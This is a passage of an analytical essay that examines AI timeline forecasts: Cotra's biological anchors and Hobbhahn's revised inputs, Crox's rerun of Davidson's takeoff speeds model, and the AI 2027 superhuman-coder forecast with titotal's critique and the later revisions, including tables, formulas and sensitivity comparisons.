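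Another critic argued that when a model's answer depends mostly on one number its author made up, the modelling should lower our confidence. This is a fair complaint about the 78% estimate for 2100, because Cotra considered her price forecasts unreliable after 2040, as *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* notes.

Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that the model is still useful because it calculates what follows from them. But he thought nostalgebraist had been right in spirit. Nostalgebraist had remarked in passing that the 34% without better hardware came entirely from the forecast of algorithmic progress, which rested on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra "spent time on the wrong things". This turned out to be a better criticism than the argument about Moore's Law it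 was meant to support.

### Hobbhahn's revision

In 2022 Hobbhahn kept Cotra's framework and changed the inputs he disagreed with. His best-guess inputs moved the median from about 2052 to 2036, and a more aggressive set moved it to 2032.

| Input | Cotra | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
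| Time for prices to halve | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Operations per second, compared with the brain | 10 times as many | A third as many | A tenth as many |
| Weight on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors | 25% | 34% | 56% |
| Median date | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |

Alexander credits Hobbhahn with correctly guessing that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. Hobbhahn's best guess for the halving time is close to Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, so in effect he removed Cotra's adjustment. He still guessed much slower progress than the yearly tripling in Crox's comparison, which equals a halving time of about seven and a half months.

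Much of his earlier date came from making *F* about 30 times smaller, which lowers the requirement about 500-fold on Cotra's assumption that *P* changes with *F*. In the simplified model, this brings the date forward by about seven years, and his changes to algorithms and prices together bring it forward by about five. His forecast moved in the direction that the growth data later supported, but largely because of a guess about brains and neural networks that the data can't confirm.

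Hobbhahn said that he had collected his disagreements before he saw what dates they implied, and that he would have argued for later dates if they had supported them. That order would rule out tuning, though readers have only his word for it. He then moved his personal median later, to 2041, to allow for wars, pandemics and other events outside the model. By December 2023 he had abandoned that caution, and his median for AGI was 2030 or earlier. Cotra had also moved her median earlier, to 2040, in an August 2022 update that Rose Hadshar describes.

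### What a sensitivity analysis would have found

Hobbhahn also thought the model was overconfident. Cotra gave the training requirement a very wide distribution but entered the halving times for prices and algorithms as single values, so the final distribution did not reflect her uncertainty about them. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes the same criticism and concludes that the final distribution should be much wider. It acknowledges that Cotra made modest claims and performed a sensitivity analysis. She published conservative and aggressive forecasts alongside her best guess, and a spreadsheet in which readers could change the inputs.

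Alexander suggests that a more formal analysis, with distributions for these inputs, might have identified them as crucial. The simplified model gives an idea of what that analysis might show. Each row changes one input and keeps the others at Cotra's values. Spending and prices vary from half to double her figures, and the algorithms input varies across the range of published estimates she cites.

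| Input | Range | Date for the medium-horizon anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon length | Short anchor to long anchor | 2043–2056 |
| Operations per subjective second | 10^15 to 10^17 | 2045–2054 |
| Doubling time of spending | 1 to 4 years | 2041–2056 |
| Halving time of prices | 1.25 to 5 years | 2042–2055 |
| Halving time from algorithms | 13 to 36 months | 2041–2051 |

No input affects the date much more than the others. Algorithmic progress moves it by about ten years, slightly less than horizon length does. From this comparison, Cotra would have learned that the input she had studied least mattered roughly as much as the one that worried her most, which would have been a good reason to look for more evidence. She might then have asked whether an image-recognition benchmark from 2012 was a good guide to the frontier.

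But a sensitivity analysis wouldn't have corrected the error by itself, because it can only test the values that someone thinks of trying. A halving time of seven and a half months, which gives 2035, is outside the range of every estimate she cites. A Monte Carlo simulation over the same range would have put more probability on the 2030s, because fast progress combined with a low requirement gives an early date. With a 13-month halving time, for example, the short-horizon anchor falls in 2036 instead of 2043. But the simulation would still have given almost no probability to the growth that actually occurred.

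Asking other forecasters for their ranges could have made Cotra's forecast worse, because her spending estimate turned out to be nearly right and theirs would have moved it in the wrong direction. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared Cotra's inputs with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The tournament's median forecast was that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, and its later forecasts implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years. Putting that doubling time into the simplified model moves the date from 2049 to 2062.

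## The takeoff speeds model rerun with measured inputs

In Cotra's model, AI doesn't affect the pace of progress until someone can afford to train a transformative system. Davidson's 2023 takeoff speeds model keeps her estimate of the computation required, but in his model weaker systems speed up research and attract investment before then. In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with the same equations and newer input data, so his rerun shows how much the original forecast date depended on the inputs.

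### How automation speeds up progress

Davidson splits the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

Effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means the quality of the training algorithms, and it doubles when the same result takes half as much computation.

The simulation then converts effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. "Readily" means organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year. In the best-guess run, 10^32 effective FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10^36 is enough for all of them. Davidson interpolates for shares in between, as he explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*.

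Automation then affects research. If AI takes over half the tasks in a field, people can concentrate on the other half and get twice as much done. AI can also do far more of its own half than people did, but the remaining human tasks limit how much that helps. With Davidson's guess about how tight this bottleneck is, automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by between

1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³

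That is a factor of 2 to 8 for half of all tasks and 1.25 to about 2 for a fifth. Faster research improves software and hardware, which raises effective compute and lets AI automate more tasks. Automation also makes the economy larger, so there is more money for training. Once AI can automate about 6% of the economy's tasks, Davidson assumes that investors and governments "wake up" to its potential and spend much more.

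He calculated the time from 20% to 100% automation in several ways:

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple extrapolation of human investment | 8 |
| Full model without AI automation | 12 |
| Full model with AI automation | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

The fall from 12 years to 5 follows from Davidson's assumptions about automation and was not itself an input. Someone who accepted all of those assumptions could easily have failed to foresee it.

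The median of the simulations is lower partly because Davidson rejected combinations of inputs that would have let the AI of the time automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of hardware and software research. This reduced the typical gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% automation from a factor of 10,000 to about 2,000. He then adjusted the results by eye, adding about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year to allow for sudden jumps in ability, and otherwise making takeoff about 30% longer to allow for practical delays. His personal median stayed at three years.

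### Measured and judged inputs

Davidson fitted some inputs to historical data. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had produced about five doublings in FLOP per dollar. For software, weaker evidence gave 1.25 doublings. Davidson called his estimate of past spending growth "shaky". He also adopted Cotra's assumption that software efficiency doubles every two and a half years, although most measurements suggested one to two years. He warned that assuming faster progress would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

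He had to guess how fast spending would grow once investors recognised AI's economic potential. He chose 17% a year for hardware research, partly by looking at American defence and space research after the Second World War, and 25% for software research. He also used his own judgment to set the 6% threshold at which investors would recognise that potential.

According to his own sensitivity analysis, the two inputs that matter most for takeoff speed are the effective compute needed for AGI and the size of the gap between 20% and 100% automation. Nobody had measured either. For the gap, he considered several rough comparisons:

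- OpenAI used about 300 times as much computation to train GPT-3 as to train GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which implies a factor of about 10^5.
- Data on human brain size and IQ suggested a factor of only 10 to 100, if one extrapolated "heroically".
- If short-horizon training is enough for the first 20% of tasks but the last ones need long-horizon training, the factor is more than 10^5.

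Tom Davidson estimated that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would take 10^4 times as much effective training compute as AI able to perform 20% of them, and he thought anything from 10 to 10^8 was plausible. He took the training compute requirement for AGI from Biological Anchors. When he lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034.

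### What Crox changed

Crox made two changes in the interactive version of the model, which Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced.

He first replaced the growth rate of effective compute. In the original settings, the world economy grows by 3% a year, the share of it spent on AI chips by 19%, and the share of those chips used for the largest training run by 55%. Software improves by roughly 24%. Together these give

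1.03 × 1.19 × 1.55 × 1.24 ≈ 2.4 per year

and slow progress in hardware brings the figure to about 2.5. Epoch AI's later measurements showed the computation used in training growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms becoming three times as efficient, so Crox put the growth of effective compute at about 12-fold.

The other change relied on Crox's judgment that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks. He chose 2.5% as his central estimate and put the systems' effective compute at about 10^27. In Davidson's best-guess run, AI can't automate any of the general economy's tasks below 10^30, and the threshold for research is only slightly lower. To fit 2.5% automation at 10^27, Crox lowered the compute requirement for every level of automation, which cut the requirement for full automation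 from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32.

He read this share of research tasks off the curve for the whole economy. Davidson had assumed that research is somewhat easier to automate than other work, so the new requirement may be a little too low.

The table gives the date of full automation under each combination of inputs.

| Growth of effective compute | Requirement of 10^36 | Requirement of 2 × 10^32 |
|---|---|---|
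| 2.5-fold a year | 2040 | 2032 |
| 12-fold a year | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

Crox credited the growth data with about half of the change. That is correct if the growth rate is changed first, but if the requirement is changed first, the requirement accounts for eight of the eleven or twelve years. Averaging the results from the two orders, as A and B did with their forecasts, attributes about 60% of the change to the judged share and 40% to the measured growth.

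### Why Alexander's figures differ

In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander writes that Crox's rerun moved Davidson's forecast from 2043 to 2030, but those dates come from different calculations. The 2043 date is the median of Davidson's simulations, while Crox started from a single run with best-guess inputs, which gave 2040. Davidson's summary gives 2044 for a best-guess run. Davidson also writes there that dates come about five years sooner if an AI can make up for less training by thinking for longer, which probably explains the difference between 2044 and 2040.

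The 2030 date is roughly the average of three scenarios, in which full automation arrives in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. Crox calculated them in spreadsheets that left out most of the model's feedback from automation, and assumed in two of them that growth would slow. The full model with both changes gave a date of late 2028.

The growth figures differ because Alexander's 10.7 assumes that computation grows 3.6-fold a year, whereas Crox's 12 assumes at least fourfold growth. Alexander says Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold, which is higher than the 2.5 in the interactive version's original settings.

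### Input error and structural error

A forecast has an input error if its equations are adequate but a number in them is wrong. It has a structural error if the equations leave out or misrepresent something important, so that even perfect inputs would give the wrong date. Replacing a guess with a measurement can correct an input error, but any structural error will remain.

The error was in an input, the growth rate. Correcting it moved the forecast by more than five years, in the direction Davidson had said faster software progress would move it, without any change to the equations. This is good evidence that such models do more than restate their authors' guesses. If Davidson had only named 2040, the new data would have suggested an earlier date, but nobody could have calculated how much earlier his assumptions implied.

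Even this correction required some judgment, because Epoch AI measured how fast software improved, while the model requires separate inputs for the growth of research effort and the improvement each doubling of research produces. Crox kept Davidson's figure of 1.25 doublings of software per doubling of research, which other work by Epoch AI supported, and made research effort grow 2.4-fold a year. Software efficiency then grows by a factor of 2.4^1.25, or about 3, each year. But if each doubling of research produced 2.5 doublings of software, effort growing only 1.55-fold a year would also give a factor of 3. The two versions fit the measurement equally well but produce different forecasts once AI starts doing research. A tenfold increase in cumulative research would make software about 18 times as efficient in Crox's version and about 300 times as efficient in the other.

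The lower requirement is even less certain, because a single estimate of what AI can do now can't determine both the requirement for full automation and the gap between 20% and 100% automation. Crox treated the conflict between Davidson's curve and the systems of 2024 as a sign that 10^36 was too high. But the curve would also give those systems 2.5% of tasks if the requirement stayed at 10^36 and the gap widened from 10^4 to about 10^6.3, which is within the range Davidson considered plausible. A simple extrapolation at 12-fold growth from late 2024, ignoring any help from AI, reaches Crox's requirement in late 2029 and the original one in 2033.

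Alexander notes that 2030 "matches the current vibes". Crox's rerun could be right, but this agreement is weak evidence for it, because the people who hold that opinion have seen the same growth in computation and used the same AI systems, and some have read forecasts like Davidson's. Crox also chose 2.5% when many people in the field already expected AGI within a few years.

### Objections to the equations

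One critic examined the model's code and found a problem in the curve that links effective compute to automation. The code spaces the thresholds below 20% according to the size of the gap above 20%, so making the final tasks harder to automate makes the early ones easier, for no obvious reason. If the requirement for the hardest tasks rises from 10^36 to 10^39 effective FLOP and the 20% threshold stays fixed, the threshold for automating 5% of tasks falls from about 10^30.6 to 10^29.5, and investors start increasing their spending on AI faster about two and a half years sooner.

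The critic rewrote the curve so that the early thresholds stayed fixed. In a test where AI went from 20% to 100% with almost no extra computation, the two curves gave AGI dates about two years apart. Davidson had said he expected the real curve to have a different shape, and had chosen his partly so that it could accommodate gaps of very different sizes. Crox also tried a smoother curve, which made little difference to his date. The flaw seems to matter more for forecasts of early milestones, or for unusual gaps, than for the rerun's main result.

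The same critic disputed Davidson's conclusion that, if the requirement for AGI stays fixed, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier. Davidson's explanation was that a wide gap makes useful AI available sooner, and that AI helps with the remaining research. The critic accepted that this follows from the equations but not that it is generally true. Whatever makes the later tasks hard to automate might also make it harder for AI to substitute for human researchers, which could delay AGI. Davidson's simulations do link some inputs, such as the requirement and the gap, but his conclusion comes from changing one input while holding the others fixed.

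Another reader doubted that equations from growth economics could predict technological progress from research spending. Davidson replied that he knew of no better method. His equations match a simple extrapolation as long as research effort grows at its usual pace, but an extrapolation would underestimate progress if AI and new investment made effort grow much faster. He had also simulated a wide range of returns to research, in case the historical relationship broke down.

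Part of this disagreement can be expressed through the model's setting for how much researchers get in each other's way. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.6 times as fast (2^0.7) when the setting is 0.7, but only 7% faster when it is 0.1. A reviewer who lowered the setting from 0.7 to 0.1 reported that full automation came about five years later on the best-guess inputs, almost as large a change as Crox got from the growth data.

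Davidson conceded that his model left out some important things, including whether AI companies could earn enough to justify their spending and what it would cost to obtain training data. He also assumed that people whose tasks AI takes over immediately move to the remaining ones. He thought this simplification mattered less in AI research than elsewhere, because AI was more likely to take over parts of a researcher's job than all of it.

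The model's most basic assumption is that enough computation would have produced AGI even with the algorithms of 2020. As with A's model, someone who thinks AGI requires a new idea can't express that view by changing a number, because even a very high computation requirement implies that more computation would eventually be enough.

### How much AI research AI can do

Crox based his 2.5% on indirect evidence, none of which measures the share of tasks AI could automate by Davidson's definition. In METR's tests of AI research tasks, the best systems of late 2024 did about as well as human experts when both had roughly four hours. Researchers interviewed by Epoch AI expected AI to automate programming before it could come up with research ideas. Crox also guessed that a researcher earning $500,000 a year might spend $500 a month on AI tools, a little over 1% of their pay.

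The exact share matters relatively little. On Davidson's curve, changing the estimate from 1% to 10% lowers the requirement by about a factor of ten, which is less than a year of progress at 12-fold growth. The result depends most on Crox's judgment that systems with 10^27 effective FLOP could automate a meaningful share at all, since the original inputs implied that they couldn't.

Some AI researchers have since reported that AI makes them more than twice as fast, and one said it made him over 30 times as fast on some days. These reports probably overstate the effect on the whole field, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. If research as a whole were twice as fast, Davidson's formula would imply that AI had automated between 21% and 50% of its tasks. Automating 2.5% would make research only 3% to 8% faster. In February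 2026 Astral Codex Ten judged that AI's contribution to its own improvement had "barely begun to have effects".

In Crox's central scenario, the share passes 20% by the end of 2026, which would make research at least 25% faster if laboratories adopted the AI immediately. A much smaller speed-up would count against his forecast, but it wouldn't show which part was wrong. The share could be lower than he expected, or laboratories could be slow to adopt AI that is already capable enough, a delay that Davidson's equations leave out.

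## AI 2027: the assumption that each doubling comes faster

Davidson had to guess how much computation full automation would take. The AI 2027 timelines forecast avoids that guess by extending METR's measured trend in time horizons until AI can do a programmer's work. But the trend can be extended in more than one way, and the forecast gives a large probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

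### The superhuman coder and two ways of dating it

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story, published in April 2025, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied it, estimated when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. By definition, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The definition covers the coding needed for experiments but not deciding which experiments to run.

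Their first method, time-horizon extension, starts from the 15-minute 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They put the doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9, as a compromise between METR's long-run figure of about seven months and a recent one of 3.5. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work, but he required ten working years on METR's tasks because he had doubts about them. Jurkovic, then at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR, set the threshold at only a month and a half. They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough and subtracted about one because companies' internal systems are better than the ones they release. Both median forecasts fell in 2027.

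Lifland gave a 45% chance that the trend is exponential, 45% that it is superexponential and 10% that its growth slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The second method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from the point when AI reaches a very high score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. The forecasters estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, would close each remaining gap between that AI and a superhuman coder. Lifland trusted this method more. The table gives the median estimates, including those of the forecasting company FutureSearch.

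| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

This method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch's later date comes mostly from doubts about whether AI can work without clear feedback, cope with huge codebases and overcome obstacles that nobody has listed. The shape of METR's trend doesn't explain the delay, because FutureSearch expected the gap in task length to close fastest. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, the FutureSearch forecasters added about another year for government intervention, company setbacks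 and the chance that companies have other priorities.

### How the curve reaches infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic described the superexponential curve in words. The equation comes from titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025. Let *T*₀ be the length of the first doubling and *a* the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The second doubling then takes (1 − *a*)*T*₀, the third takes (1 − *a*)²*T*₀, and the time needed for *n* doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

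*t* = *T*₀ · (1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*) / *a*

After *n* doublings, the starting horizon *H*₀ has grown to *H*₀ · 2^*n*. Solving the first equation for *n* and substituting it gives

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ · (1 − *at*/*T*₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − *a*))

The exponent is negative, so the horizon grows without limit as the bracket shrinks to zero. The bracket reaches zero at *t* = *T*₀/*a*, after infinitely many doublings. With *T*₀ = 4.5 months and *a* = 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, which is January 2029 counting from April 2025. That date doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the threshold for a superhuman coder.

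The next table compares this curve with steady doublings every 4.5 months. It leaves out the adjustments for cost, speed and unreleased systems.

| Starting horizon | Threshold | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 20,000 hours (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 minutes | 1,200 working years | 104 months | 41 months |
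| 15 nanoseconds | 20,000 hours | 234 months | 45 months |

Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds for what a superhuman coder must be able to do differ by a factor of 80. That difference shifts the forecast by 28 months if every doubling takes the same time, but by only eight months if each takes 10% less time than the one before. Assuming that doublings get faster therefore makes the forecast much less sensitive to their disagreement.

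The last row is based on a test that titotal credits to a Reddit user, who reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. An AI with that horizon could do nothing useful, but the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035, and the most likely date was the middle of 2026. The change shifted the runs with steady or slowing doublings, which moved the median by several years. The superexponential runs barely moved, and there were enough of them to keep the most likely date where it was.

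A 15-nanosecond horizon is implausible for the best AI of 2025, so a smaller error is a fairer test. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon had been 30 minutes, steady doublings would reach Lifland's threshold 4.5 months sooner, but the superexponential curve would reach it less than a month sooner. The measured starting horizon therefore has little effect on the forecast in the superexponential runs.

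The measured pace matters a great deal because the whole wait is proportional to *T*₀. The value of *a* also matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it. Reaching Lifland's threshold would take 51 months if each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, 37 months if each were 10% shorter, and 28 months if each were 15% shorter. Lifland and Jurkovic drew most of their inputs from wide distributions but entered *a* as exactly 10% in every superexponential run. titotal called *a* "one of the most impactful parameters in the whole model" and objected that they gave no reason for the value.

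### Speedups inside the exponential case

The label "exponential" is also misleading, as titotal pointed out, because AI speeds up AI research in every run of the simulation. With Lifland's median inputs, algorithms improve at 1.1 times the 2024 pace at the start and 8.5 times that pace when the superhuman coder arrives. Algorithms account for half of all progress in the model, so overall progress accelerates from about 1.05 to 4.75 times the 2024 pace. A doubling that always requires the same amount of progress therefore takes 4.3 months at the start and less than one month at the end.

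A hand calculation like the one Keepin used on the IIASA energy models can show how much each kind of acceleration contributes. It starts with Lifland's 73 months if doubling times stay constant, or 37 if they shrink, and adds four months for cost and speed. To include research speedups, it multiplies that total by about 0.52, the average number of calendar months that a month of progress at the 2024 pace takes with those speedups. It then subtracts one month for unreleased systems and counts from April 2025.

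| | With research speedups | Without research speedups |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | December 2026 | July 2028 |
| Steady doublings | July 2028 | August 2031 |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that, with median inputs and research speedups, the simulation gives January 2027 if each doubling comes faster than the last and September 2028 if not. The hand calculation is within two months of both dates, so a few inputs are enough to reproduce the model's date without a computer.

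Removing either the shrinking doublings or the speedups delays the superhuman coder by about a year and a half, and removing both delays it by more than four and a half years. The early date therefore depended on both assumptions. Removing only the shrinking doublings would still have given a date of 2028.

Lifland and Jurkovic were right to say that their preferred method, the second, relied much less on the assumption that each doubling comes faster. Its central estimates put the AI that masters RE-Bench at a horizon of nearly three hours and the next milestone at about 90 hours, which is five doublings away. If the first doubling takes three months, all five take 15 months at a steady pace and 12 if each comes faster than the last. But the method relied heavily on research speedups, and without them Lifland's median was four years later, according to titotal.

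The second method also included some of the superexponential assumption through its doubling time. The forecasters assumed this would fall from 4.5 months to about three by the time AI masters RE-Bench, partly because each doubling might be faster than the last. They used the shorter figure in every run, including those meant to have a constant doubling time. In their reply, they accepted that this wasn't ideal.

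titotal also ran the speedups backwards, as a rough back-test. The equation implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. This turned out to be a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code made algorithms improve 3.06 times as fast as in 2024, when Lifland had intended 1.87. The fix delayed the median by about nine months. A back-test that takes an afternoon had found an error that hundreds of readers of the scenario, and the forecasters themselves, had missed.

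### The RE-Bench curve that never entered the simulation

RE-Bench gives AI agents and human experts the same research problems and scores their solutions. The median expert scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic defined mastery as 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve. The logistic curve they fitted to the record scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

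The early part of a logistic curve gives little information about its ceiling. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, although METR's estimates of the highest achievable scores averaged 1.67. They reported that raising or lowering the ceiling by 0.25 moved the forecast date by only about half a year. titotal replied that every ceiling they had tried was comfortably above 1.5, and that with a ceiling of 1.4 AI would never reach 1.5. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, the curve was already almost flat in 2025. titotal didn't believe that result either, but it suggests that the forecast depended mostly on the guessed ceiling.

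titotal found that none of this affected the forecast, because the simulation code didn't use the curve. The code drew the date of mastery from a range each forecaster had typed in. The curve's 80% range ran from early 2026 to early 2027, Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026.

At first titotal called this a falsehood, then apologised after learning that the write-up did list the forecasters' own ranges. The original text, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, lists them with a comment that the curve was probably slightly too fast, because no AI had set a new record in early 2025. The comment supports a later date, but Jurkovic's range begins months before the curve's. The forecasters replied that the curve had informed their judgment and reworded the text to say so. They also basically agreed that the RE-Bench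 step had no point, blamed it largely on a deadline, and left it out of their next model.

The repackaging objection is correct here. The date came from the forecasters' judgment, though a reader who saw a curve fitted to benchmark data would naturally assume it came from the data.

### The arguments for superexponential growth

In the original forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons to expect each doubling to come faster than the last. METR's trend had recently sped up, and going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems easier for a person than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, going from one month to two should take a little over 60% as long as going from one day to two. titotal doubted that the second reason applies to AI, because AI learns from examples, and the internet has far more tutorials for short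 jobs than for projects that take a year.

In a footnote, the forecasters added that companies now release their systems sooner after training them. titotal showed that this counts against the assumption, since a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it was. The forecasters withdrew the argument and also agreed that the recent speed-up was weak evidence. Peter Johnson, whose criticism prompted the first revision of the model, had also objected to using the speed-up as evidence. If AI is already speeding up research, that alone could explain why the trend steepened, so treating the steepening as evidence for shrinking doubling times as well would count it twice.

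In a longer reply late in 2025, the forecasters relied on two other arguments and said they should have given superexponential growth a probability higher than 45%. The first is that METR measures a task's length by how long a person takes to do it, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to reach infinity at that amount, which can't happen if it keeps doubling at a steady rate.

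To test this, Lifland imagined human programmers working 100 times faster than normal, who could attempt a task 100 times while an ordinary programmer attempts it once. If each attempt had a 1.6% chance of success, and they could tell when they had succeeded, they would solve the task about 80% of the time. They would do at least this well at any task length where ordinary programmers succeed at least 1.6% of the time, so their 80% time horizon could well be infinite. titotal found an infinite horizon unreasonable, but seems to have understood it as a task that takes a person forever. The forecasters' definition only requires that the AI's success rate never drop below 80%, however long the task.

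The other argument is that short tasks mostly require specialised knowledge, where knowing one fact seldom helps with the next, while long tasks mostly require planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. Someone who does these well on a one-year project can probably do them on a two-year project, so an AI that learns these skills should progress quickly through the longer tasks.

Both arguments make it plausible that doublings will eventually take less time. They give much weaker support for this starting at a horizon of 15 minutes, or for each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. The forecasters accepted that the horizon could conceivably double at a steady pace up to several months and rise sharply only after that. Lifland's intuition, based on coding projects he had worked on, was that the effect becomes substantial somewhere between weeks and months. He estimated how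 hard successive doublings would be without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. His answers implied that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He looked for a better function, didn't find one that was equally simple, and kept the old one.

The forecasters also responded to the 15-nanosecond test, arguing that the length of a doubling should depend on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lengthen the first doubling to match. Under that rule, a doubling at 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and a starting horizon of 30 minutes would bring the forecast forward by the full 4.5 months. This is a coherent defence of the curve but not of the simulation, in which the two inputs were separate. Lifland had already conceded to Johnson that the results were unreasonable for very low starting horizons.

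The forecasters gave a weaker reply to the complaint that they had treated the 15-minute starting point as exact. They said that adding uncertainty would have made little difference. This is true, but in the superexponential runs the reason is that the curve barely depends on the starting point.

Extending the curve backwards gives it some support. Starting from 15 minutes in early 2025, the 10% curve reaches two seconds about 69 months earlier, in 2019. That is close to the 2020 release of GPT-3, for which METR's figure is two seconds. Steady doublings every 4.5 months would put that level in late 2021. The forecasters said that the match was partly luck, since they hadn't checked it before publishing, and they doubted that a two-second horizon means much. titotal showed that other curves fit the same data just as well.

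The forecasters responded to the criticism that their model was too complicated for so few data points. They said they would have adjusted for the missing factors by intuition anyway, and that writing the adjustments down was more transparent. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### The May 2025 revision

Lifland revised both methods within weeks of publication. The median for time-horizon extension moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the median for benchmarks and gaps moved from December 2028 to March 2030. Lifland and Jurkovic list what each change did on its own:

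| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Shrinking doublings can begin at a later stage | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
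| New forecast of growth in research staff | No change | 4 months later |
| New forecast of growth in computation | No change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about *a* | 1 month later | 1 month later |

These changes came from criticism and second thoughts, not from new measurements of AI. The largest was a correction to the research speedups, for which Lifland borrowed from Davidson's model the assumption that each doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress.

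The chance that doubling times shrink from the start fell from 45% to 25%, but most of the remaining runs now switched to shrinking doubling times at some longer horizon. By titotal's count, about 90% of runs eventually became superexponential. titotal thought this made less sense than before, because the recent speed-up can't be used as evidence for runs that are still exponential today. That objection is fair, though a delayed start fits the argument about planning skills better than a start at a 15-minute horizon does.

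Making *a* uncertain delayed the medians by only a month, but *a* may still be important. Values above and below 10% push the date in opposite directions, which roughly cancels out at the median but widens the range around it. Lifland also published runs without the shrinking doublings, without the speedups, and without either. He concluded that the speedups mattered in both methods, and that the shrinking doublings mattered much more in time-horizon extension.

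Fixing the speedup bug as well brought the median for time-horizon extension to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 had fallen from about 55% to about 30% since April, mostly because of corrections to errors that two outside critics had found.

### The AI Futures Model of December 2025

The AI Futures Model replaced both methods with a single one. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. This is a somewhat lower bar than the old milestone, the superhuman coder. For comparison, the group also calculated a date for the superhuman coder, which moved from January 2027 to December 2031 with Lifland's median inputs.

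*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes roughly two of those five years to a smaller effect from AI speeding up research, one to treating the computation used in experiments as a separate limit on research, one to slower expected growth in computation and staff, and one to new parameter estimates. Within the part due to new estimates, 0.6 years reflects measured 80% time horizons that had grown more slowly than Lifland's old inputs implied. New data on AI performance therefore explain only about an eighth of the five-year change.

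The model kept the shrinking doublings, with *a* at about 8% instead of 10%. The horizon now depends on effective compute, so each doubling needs 8% less growth in effective compute than the one before. How long that takes depends on how fast effective compute is growing. When Kokotajlo removed the shrinkage and kept his other inputs, his date for an automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. Removing it from the April 2025 model with Lifland's inputs had delayed the forecast by only 20 months, partly because the exaggerated research speedups were already bringing the date forward so much.

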